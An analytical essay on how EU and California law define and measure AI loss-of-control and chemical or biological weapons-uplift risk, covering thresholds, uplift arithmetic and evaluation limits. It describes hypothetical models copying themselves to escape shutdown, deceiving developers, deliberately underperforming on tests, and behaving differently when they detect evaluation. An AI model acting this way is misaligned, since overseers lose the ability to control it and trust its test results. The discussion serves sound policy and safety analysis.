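# Loss of control and chemical or biological weapon uplift as legal categories of AI risk: how regulators define and measure them

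## What the law has to define and what a regulator has to measure

Loss of control and weapons uplift are two kinds of catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Weapons uplift is the increase a model causes in a malicious person's chance of making or using a chemical or biological weapon, or in the damage the weapon would do, compared with the same person working without the model.

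In 2025, developers became obliged to assess both risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their products. Systemic risks are roughly those that arise from frontier capabilities and can spread widely through the Union market. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its part on these duties, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine, including loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, followed in September and classes both as catastrophic risks.

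An example of uplift would be a chatbot helping someone with a grievance and no laboratory training who is trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. Each time a step fails, the chatbot diagnoses the problem as an experienced colleague would, and the person continues when they would otherwise have given up. An example of loss of control would be a model that runs a company's servers and, by the time an engineer orders it to stop, has already copied itself to machines the engineer cannot reach. Both examples are invented, and much of the regulator's difficulty is that the law requires developers to measure the danger of events that nobody has seen at catastrophic scale.

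### Three jobs for a definition

A legal definition in this field can determine which developers the law covers, what they must assess, and when they must act. California's statute uses a separate term for each purpose. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must assess "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the statute lists. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

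Wording that does one of these jobs well can be useless for another. When California's Department of Technology reviews who the law covers, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Those criteria favour a plain number. A definition of what to assess has to be as wide as the harm it is meant to prevent, and a trigger for action has to refer to something a person can observe on a given day. For example, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", one of California's listed kinds of incident, describes what a company should worry about but does not specify which test result should stop a release.

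### Hazard, risk and the properties of a model

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Risk is a narrower term, which *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A model that can explain how to make a toxin is clearly a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on how many people would try, how many would succeed, and how many others they would hurt.

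The word "combination" does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death, and a legislature might well reject that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators in other industries more often set several pairs of probability and severity values, so that the tolerable frequency of an accident can depend on how many people it would kill.

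The risk depends on three properties. A capability is what a model can do. A propensity is what it tends to do. An affordance is what its tools, permissions and setting allow it to do. In the example of the runaway server model, the capability is copying itself, the propensity is carrying on against instructions, and the affordance is the network access that the company gave it. The event requires all three. The European Commission code lists sources of risk under similar headings. Its capabilities include the ability to evade human oversight, its propensities include "power-seeking", and its affordances include access to tools or critical infrastructure.

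### Four places to draw a line

A regulator can set a threshold based on the amount of training computation, a level of capability, an estimated level of risk, or harm that has already occurred. Only the last directly measures the harm the law is meant to prevent, but it is met too late to protect the people harmed.

| Line | What it measures directly | What it stands in for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
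| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Capability and, through it, risk | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California |
| Capability | Performance on tests | What the model could do outside the test, and so risk | A level of skill that triggers stronger safeguards |
| Estimated risk | Nothing directly; it is a calculation from tests, models and judgement | The true probability and severity of harm | A cap on the rise in the chance of an attack |
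| Harm that has occurred | Deaths, injuries, damage | The danger of similar events to come | A duty to report a serious incident |

Compute is the easiest measure to count, and developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is also the least directly related to harm. Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. European law uses it in much the same way. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is systemically risky if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, and it can amend the threshold. *Recital 111* describes the threshold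 as "initial" and calls for capability benchmarks alongside it.

That caution is there because capability can rise while the computation count stays the same. Better data and more efficient algorithms have this effect, as does extra computation at the time of use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies as a growing source of recent gains. California's total includes the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses while answering.

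Capability thresholds are one step closer to harm. Signatories of the European Commission code must define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for error and change, for instance in case their tests missed some of a model's capabilities. They choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. However, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must choose it in advance, so they cannot quietly adjust their tolerance when a release date is near.

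In principle a limit on risk itself would be better than either. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues, who collect these figures, think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to be used this way. They recommend first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then modelling the routes from a capability to a harm, then setting the capability threshold where the modelled risk would cross the limit, and relying mainly on that threshold in practice. A company that skips the first two steps and asks only whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, may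 set its threshold too low and restrict models that pose little danger.

The European code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it allows estimates as loose as "moderate". A regulator cannot add up such estimates or compare them across companies.

### Acting before harm and after it

Rules that apply before harm occurs, such as the European code's rule against proceeding with a model unless its risks are acceptable, depend on predictions. Other rules apply after harm and are based on events. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", for example, includes a death, serious damage to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This second kind of rule is far easier to apply because investigators have facts to work with. It suits harms that are frequent and limited, where investigators can use what they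 learn from one case in the next.

Rules that apply only after harm has occurred are poorly suited to an epidemic. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, recommends tests and capability thresholds before deployment wherever consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. Acting this early means acting on thin evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Lawmakers have tried to find middle ground. The European code directs signatories to learn from near misses, and one part of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke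 this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Any threshold set in advance will be over-inclusive, catching harmless cases, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the trade-off for compute, with the frontier then at about 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only future models with novel and unpredictable abilities, though models at 10²⁵ might already be dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁴ would be the most cautious but might burden developers for no benefit. The balance also changes over time. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission code assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned on publication that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. California's legislature knowingly accepted some under-inclusion,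 conceding in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a further law.

Verbal definitions of loss of control can also be too broad or too narrow. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition. A US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines it to include any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that ignores an instruction to keep its answers short. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude a model that escaped for a week before engineers shut it down. Stix and colleagues worry that officials will raise false alarms or miss early signs, and they propose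 degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold.

### Uplift as a difference or a ratio

Uplift is a counterfactual quantity. It compares what happens when a person has the model with what would have happened if the same person had not. The comparison can be a subtraction or a division:

Difference = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

Ratio = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

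Suppose a would-be attacker's chance of success rises from 1% to 3%. This can be correctly described as a tripling, a rise of two percentage points, or two more expected successes per 100 attempts, but the three descriptions sound very different.

Ratios and percentage-point differences can also rank the same changes in opposite orders. A rise from 50% to 52% is two points and adds two expected successes in 100 attempts, but the ratio is only 1.04. A rise from 0.001% to 0.003% is threefold, but adds only two expected successes in 100,000 attempts. A developer who uses ratios would be alarmed by the second rise but not the first, while one who uses percentage points would conclude the reverse. The European code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" without specifying which of these quantities has to be significant. Calculating expected successes also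 requires the number of attempts, which no laboratory test can supply and which the model itself may change. If easier access doubles the attempts from 100 to 200 while the chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, expected successes go from one to six. The code's second test, whether a model significantly increases the potential impact of a weapon, adds severity and raises the same problem of units.

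Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Uplift studies usually compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report*'s glossary defines "marginal risk" as what a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Suppose the internet alone gives a 1% chance, models already on the market give 2.5%, and a new one gives 3%. The new model's uplift is two percentage points over the internet and half a percentage point over existing models. California's definition instead uses the standard of "expert-level assistance", which concerns the quality of the help. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on that exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

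Even once the quantity and the baseline are settled, measuring small probabilities requires large trials. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the conventional 5% significance level. The task would also have to be a harmless substitute for the real one, since it would be unethical to have volunteers build a weapon.

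### Two different objects of measurement

Measuring uplift still resembles an ordinary experiment, in which people attempt a task with the model and a comparison group attempts it without. The uncertainties are mostly about things outside the model: whether volunteers resemble real attackers, whether the substitute task resembles the real one, and how many people would ever attempt an attack.

Loss of control has no such comparison group, because the behaviour in question is the model's own. Testers have to find out whether a model could escape oversight, whether it would, and whether its setting would let it. The second question is the hardest, because some models can now recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that Apollo Research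 tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, found that the model often remarked that it was being evaluated, and concluded that the results could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned it was. Evaluation awareness can also make a test of weapons knowledge unreliable if a model holds back what it knows. The problem is worse for loss of control, because a tendency to behave well only when observed is part of what the test is meant to detect.

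For both risks, the worst behaviour that testers find sets only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do, and Casper and Mindermann judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They also ask evaluators to record the version, tools, environment and success criteria behind each result, because the outcome can depend heavily on them. For loss of control, this record shows which conditions the result covers. An operator who later gives the same model wider permissions changes the risk, and a count of training operations will not reflect that change.

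## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. A developer learns that it must assess these risks only by reading that definition together with a classification rule, a list of duties, an explanatory recital and an appendix to a voluntary code.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (the firms that build on a model and their customers). Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at or above the level of the most advanced models. The market impact can come from the number of people a model reaches or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

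Article 51 determines which models belong in the systemic-risk category, and Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Recital 110, which helps interpret the Act but imposes no duty, gives CBRN risks as an example of systemic risk and refers to lower "barriers to entry" for weapons development. Appendix 1.4 of the code uses the same phrase in its definition of weapons risk. The other risks it names are loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

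### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, the amount of computation used in training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

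The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a developer can contest the presumption at 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model still falls short of the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the developer hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

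Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, and that a model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they point out, a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would count as systemically risky even if it posed no such risk. The Act's wording mostly favours the opposite view. Article 51 requires classification if a model meets "any" of its conditions, and Recital 111 states that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The Commission's FAQ leaves some room for Hacker and colleagues' reading, because it also lets a developer argue that its model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons".

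The dispute matters for weapons uplift because, if capabilities alone are enough, a developer cannot leave the category by pointing to its safeguards. Otherwise, the developer could argue that its filters stop all dangerous requests and, if the Commission agreed, would no longer have to keep testing those filters. Relying on capabilities alone therefore seems safer, though it will sometimes burden a developer whose safeguards work.

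The word "specific" in Article 3(65) is also hard to interpret. If it covered only kinds of risk unique to frontier models, help with biological weapons might not qualify, since older models can give some help too. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some reluctance, that the word must refer to the level of risk, so that a danger is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do. This reading would measure uplift against older models and exclude any danger that old and new models pose equally, however grave. Because "most advanced" is a relative standard, a model could also lose its classification when competitors release better ones, even though its own risks have not changed.

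### A proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities

Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to identify high-impact capabilities but does not name any. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, released six outside studies on such questions. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), combines a model's results on several benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score.

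The worked example uses results from more than 30 models on four benchmarks: multiple-choice questions across many subjects (M), very hard science questions (G), difficult mathematics problems (A) and short programming tasks (H). Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weighted mix of results along which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret that mix as general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

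Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30A + 1.98H − 5.25

A regulator then picks a reference model on the border of the category and uses its score as the threshold. The study's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A hypothetical model scoring 0.70, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 on the four tests would get about 1.60 and fall inside the category, while one scoring 0.65, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.85 would get about 0.47 and fall outside it.

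To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test in stages and stop testing a model as soon as it did badly on a cheap benchmark. They would also revise the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, because leading models soon score close to the maximum on any fixed test. A developer might try to stay out of the category by making its model underperform. The researchers argue that this would hurt the developer's reputation, since customers see the same scores. They add that if the regulator gets substantially better results with the same methods, its results should prevail.

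The method would help decide who has to assess systemic risks, but it does not measure either of the two risks discussed here. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model helps with weapons or resists being shut down. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests would be no use for assessing biological capabilities. They also leave open whether their method is suitable for classification under Article 51, and the Commission has not adopted their views. A companion study, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggests counting a model's users. The number of users is a weak guide to weapons risk, because a single user might cause a catastrophe.

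### What signing the code achieves

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not give a detailed procedure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies one in its safety chapter, drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts and published in July 2025. Developers who do not sign the code must show that they comply with the Act by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

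A company that signs the code and follows every measure could still be found to have breached the Act. Under its first objective, the code is a guide for demonstrating compliance, but adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which goes further than the code's own text. If a term in the code conflicts with a definition in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

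### The weapons definition, phrase by phrase

The code of practice defines its first named risk as that of "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". Including accidents extends the definition beyond help for malicious people, so it would also cover a well-meaning researcher who follows a model's mistaken advice and releases a pathogen. A study of whether novices could carry out an attack would reveal little about that danger.

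The definition then lists two things that the risk "includes": "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". In the code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a developer must examine both and may have to examine more. Lower barriers matter most for people who could not otherwise make a serious attempt, while greater impact matters most for people who already could. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) associates chatbots with the first danger and the second with specialised biological models, some of which could also make attacks easier.

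The definition covers the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of weapons or related materials. A model's help with one difficult stage should be enough to meet it, at least if that help makes a significant difference to the whole attempt. Read literally, the "and" might seem to require help at every stage, but that would defeat the purpose of the rule, and signatories accept that they should interpret the code in light of its purpose.

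The definition does not quantify "significantly" or give a baseline from which to measure the lowering. The code does let developers compare models for other purposes. For instance, a developer can skip independent external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This comparison can show that a new model adds little to the existing danger, but it does not determine how much added danger would be significant.

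### The loss-of-control definition

The second definition concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The word "or" means that losing any one of these abilities is enough. For example, a model that engineers can shut down but cannot reliably modify would qualify.

"Reliably" is the hardest word in the definition to measure. No system obeys every instruction, and the definition does not specify how often a shutdown command may fail before control stops being reliable. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for a chatbot but too high for a model that runs a power station. A developer therefore has to choose an acceptable failure rate, the kind of command and the setting before it can run a test.

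The definition also does not specify which humans must keep the ability. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer shut down every copy, though each person running a copy can usually shut down their own. Control is lost at release if "humans" refers to the developer, but only when no one can stop a given copy if it refers to any human. The second reading fits the ordinary meaning of "humans" better, but it makes the developer responsible for control that other people exercise.

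The code then lists conditions from which the risk "may emerge", including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and "power-seeking behaviour". The definition does not require any of these conditions. Some are capabilities and others are propensities, so a developer needs different tests for them. In the glossary, deception includes recognising a test and deliberately underperforming, so a deceptive model can also hide the other conditions from the tester.

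The definition sets no minimum for how long the loss of control lasts or how much harm it does. Read alone, it treats a model that does not follow its operator's instructions for ten minutes as the same kind of risk as one that escapes control permanently. The Act adds a severity requirement, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. The code also lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can help make a risk systemic, but does not require it. Developers therefore have to decide which malfunctions count as a loss of control.

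### From a scenario to a decision

The code of practice turns these definitions into a procedure that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. The signatory does not have to decide whether loss of control is a relevant risk, since the four named risks are always on the list. It starts by writing scenarios for how the risk could occur. One scenario could be the invented example from the previous section, in which a model that runs a company's servers copies itself elsewhere when an engineer orders it to stop.

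Next the developer gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. The rest comes from evaluations, whose results must be accurate within the test (internal validity), a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity) and reproducible by others. The developer must also work hard to draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. For the server model, this means testing it with the tools and access that customers are likely to give it. In a weapons scenario, the testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers they have in mind. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

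Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. If a developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer then models how the scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, which it may do in words alone. However, the tiers it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable must be measurable, and for the four named risks it cannot use another type of criterion instead. The code therefore sets stricter requirements for measuring a model's capabilities than for measuring the harm that would result.

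The developer must also define tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. Capability tiers suit weapons uplift better than loss of control. One tier for the server model might be the ability to copy itself to another machine without help. If the model is below that tier, its inclinations matter less for this scenario because it could not carry out the escape. Once it reaches the tier, safety depends on whether it would try to escape and whether the safeguards would stop it, and a tier based only on capability does not measure either.

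At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level, so a developer has to describe a more dangerous model than the one it has. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The developer must apply a safety margin when it compares the model with its tiers. The margin must allow for possible improvements in the model after the assessment, things the tests may have missed, and the possibility that users or the model itself will get round the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. If a tier begins at a 60% success rate in trials, a cautious developer might treat the model as having reached it at 45%, while another might wait until 58%, and each would have to justify its choice.

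The code's precautionary recital covers cases where the science is too poor for a complete risk assessment. In it, signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle and agree to extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. The recital does not require developers to hold back a model whose risk they cannot measure, so in practice most of the caution has to come from the safety margin.

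After assessing the risks, the developer may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. Before release, it must send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

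### Who decides what is acceptable

The developer defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code does not set a maximum acceptable level of weapons or loss-of-control risk.

There are good reasons for this. There is no agreed method for converting a test score into a probability of catastrophe, and the code describes finding effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". A number fixed in 2025 might already be obsolete. Developers also know the most about their own models, and they must put their criteria in writing and defend them. The AI Office receives the full safety framework within five business days of its confirmation. It also receives at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it can partly check the developer's interpretation of the results.

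The main objection is that a company selling a product has an interest in lenient limits and in tests that make its product look good. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computation and evaluation results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

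Verification would catch a false measurement but not a tier set far too high, because the company could accurately report that its model falls below that tier. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that the tier was not "appropriate", which the code defines by reference to best practice, the state of the art or something better. The code defines best practice as what developers of such models accept among themselves as the best available. A company much laxer than its competitors would therefore be easy to challenge. If the whole industry were lax, the AI Office would have to rely on the state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond best practice, and on the Act itself. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI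 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Letting developers set the limits is defensible while the science is so immature, provided the regulator is willing to reject a poor justification. But it makes comparisons difficult, because two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions, and both be following the code.

### ESM3, a biological model outside the usual test

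These duties apply only to general-purpose models, and some of the AI models most relevant to biology may not qualify. ESM3, for example, is a family of protein models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the missing parts, which helps researchers design new proteins.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step account of a biological attack and judged that the model could make four of the steps easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that their account simplifies practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. Their evidence does not establish that ESM3 is dangerous, but the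 duty they want to apply would require finding out whether it is.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is an obstacle to covering ESM3, which generates proteins. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test: more than 10²³ training operations, plus the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 appears not to meet the second condition. The guidelines' examples of models outside the rules include one built only to model weather patterns or physical systems.

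Whether ESM3 passes the computation test depends on the version. Qureshi and colleagues attribute about 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, while Hopkins attributes that figure to the largest, which has 98 billion. Hopkins is probably right. A common rule of thumb estimates operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of units of training data. With the 771 billion units that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives about 4.5 × 10²³ operations for the largest version and 6.5 × 10²¹ for the smallest. The largest would therefore pass the test, and the smallest would fall short by a factor of about 15. Yet anyone can download the smallest version, while the developer offers the larger ones only through a service with safety filters.

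Hopkins sees two ways to bring such models within the rules. The first is to treat protein sequences as a language. The guidelines do not state that language must be human, and they count computer code as text. But they base their choice of language on the ability to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", so Qureshi and colleagues reasonably infer that the Commission meant human language. The second way, which looks more promising, is to use the guidelines' provision that a model can "exceptionally" be general-purpose without meeting the usual test if it is general enough in fact. ESM3 can predict structures, describe functions and design new sequences, but the Act does not specify whether these are many distinct tasks or variations on one.

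Success on that point would not bring ESM3 under Article 55 unless the Commission designated it, because its training used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Qureshi and colleagues note that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to be able to cover such models. But to designate ESM3, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose could not establish this, because a protein model cannot answer written questions.

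Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with revised guidelines. Hopkins prefers general guidance because decisions on individual models could be inconsistent and could miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention. Amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model that is not general-purpose would be more robust but slower. Lawmakers could also leave the AI Act unchanged and use export controls or biotechnology law, though export controls would do little about misuse inside the Union.

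### The 2026 amendments and newer guidance

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly to simplify it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the regulation as applicable from 27 July. The regulation's opening recitals discuss delayed standards for high-risk AI systems, staff training, relief for medium-sized companies, and a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. None of these changes concerns weapons uplift or loss of control.

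The amendment did not change the Act's basic approach to general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, still describes the Act as regulating these models according to their capabilities. The Commission also continues to build on the July 2025 code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and check each systemic risk. This could make it easier to identify who approved a lenient tier, but the commitment is separate from the code's definitions and tiers.

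## California's SB 53 and other American definitions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes thresholds for casualties and monetary damage in its definition of the risk, whereas the European code lets developers decide how much harm is too much. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois have copied some of SB 53's central terms.

### Harm and conduct together

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, builds "catastrophic risk" from a harm and a kind of conduct. The harm, as the first section explained, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to it is enough. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

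- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

The definition requires both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. In the codified version at Counsel Stack, a legal database, the harm appears in the opening words and the kinds of conduct are listed below it as sub-items, so the harm requirement applies to each. The sentence is long and full of the word "or", and readers can easily mistake its parts for alternatives. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection leaves out the conduct and describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1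 billion in damage. A model that killed 60 patients by putting a wrong dose into a hospital's records would fit that description but not the statute's definition, because the model neither helped with a weapon, nor committed what would be a crime, nor evaded anyone's control.

The same structure limits which losses of control count as catastrophic risks. Suppose the server model from the first section copies itself to an outside machine and then does nothing. It has evaded its developer's control, but the developer has to treat such an escape as a catastrophic risk only if the developer can foresee a material chance that it will contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The statute does not specify how large a chance is "material", so two developers could agree on how likely an escape is and still disagree about whether they have to assess it.

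The European definition concerns humans losing an ability, while California's concerns the model's behavior. If a hospital network came to depend on a model so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off, humans would arguably have lost control even though the model had not evaded them.

The second kind of conduct partly fills this gap. It requires that the model act without supervision, so it covers an agent that a criminal leaves to work alone, even if the agent does exactly what the criminal wanted. But murder and theft require a state of mind, and the statute does not explain how to attribute one to a model.

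The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helped with ten separate attacks that each injured 20 people, it would have contributed to 200 casualties, but no single incident would have exceeded 50. Developers therefore have no duty under this definition to assess the risk of many small poisonings.

### Expert-level assistance

The statute does not define "expert-level". The expert could be a graduate student who has grown similar organisms or one of the few people who have worked in a weapons programme. The phrase also describes the help rather than its effect on the person receiving it. A novice might be unable to follow an expert-level answer and might instead need a careful explanation of an elementary technique, which could fall well below that level.

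Uplift enters the definition through the requirement that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. A model that gives expert advice to someone who would have succeeded anyway, or who will fail anyway, contributes little. A developer therefore has to measure both how good the advice is and how much difference it would make to an attack on the required scale. Specialists can grade the quality of the advice from written answers, but its effect on an attack is much harder to establish. A high grade for quality does not prove that the advice would make a difference.

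### The exclusion for public information

The statute excludes risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" outside a foundation model. Without this exclusion, a developer might have to treat a model as dangerous for repeating information from a textbook.

The hard case is a model that organises information that is already public. For example, every fact relevant to a novice interested in a dangerous pathogen may be in print, but spread over dozens of papers, some of which contradict each other. The model could pick out the reliable papers, arrange their contents in order and explain them in plain language without disclosing anything secret.

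Whether the exclusion applies depends on what "the information" means. If it means the separate facts, the developer can disregard the answer because each fact is publicly accessible. The exclusion fails if it means the organised answer, because no public source offers anything in a substantially similar form. The second reading is better. The words about form would add little if it were enough for each fact to be published somewhere, and the act directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which weighs against a wide exception. But the first reading is still arguable, and a developer with a model of this kind has a reason to argue for it.

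Suppose the novice then tries something, fails, and describes the failure to the model, which works out what went wrong. The developer's argument is much weaker in this case, because the diagnosis depends on what this person did and no publication contains it. The statute lists "assistance" as the conduct, while the exclusion covers "information", and coaching is assistance that published sources cannot provide.

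Even if the exclusion does not apply, the model's help must still be expert-level. Choosing correctly between contradictory papers probably meets that standard, but producing a reading list does not. If the novice would still fail in the laboratory, the model has not materially contributed to any casualties. To test all this, a developer would have to search for a public equivalent of the answer, have specialists judge the answer's quality, and compare novices who use the model with novices who use only other sources. SB 53 does not require any of these tests by name.

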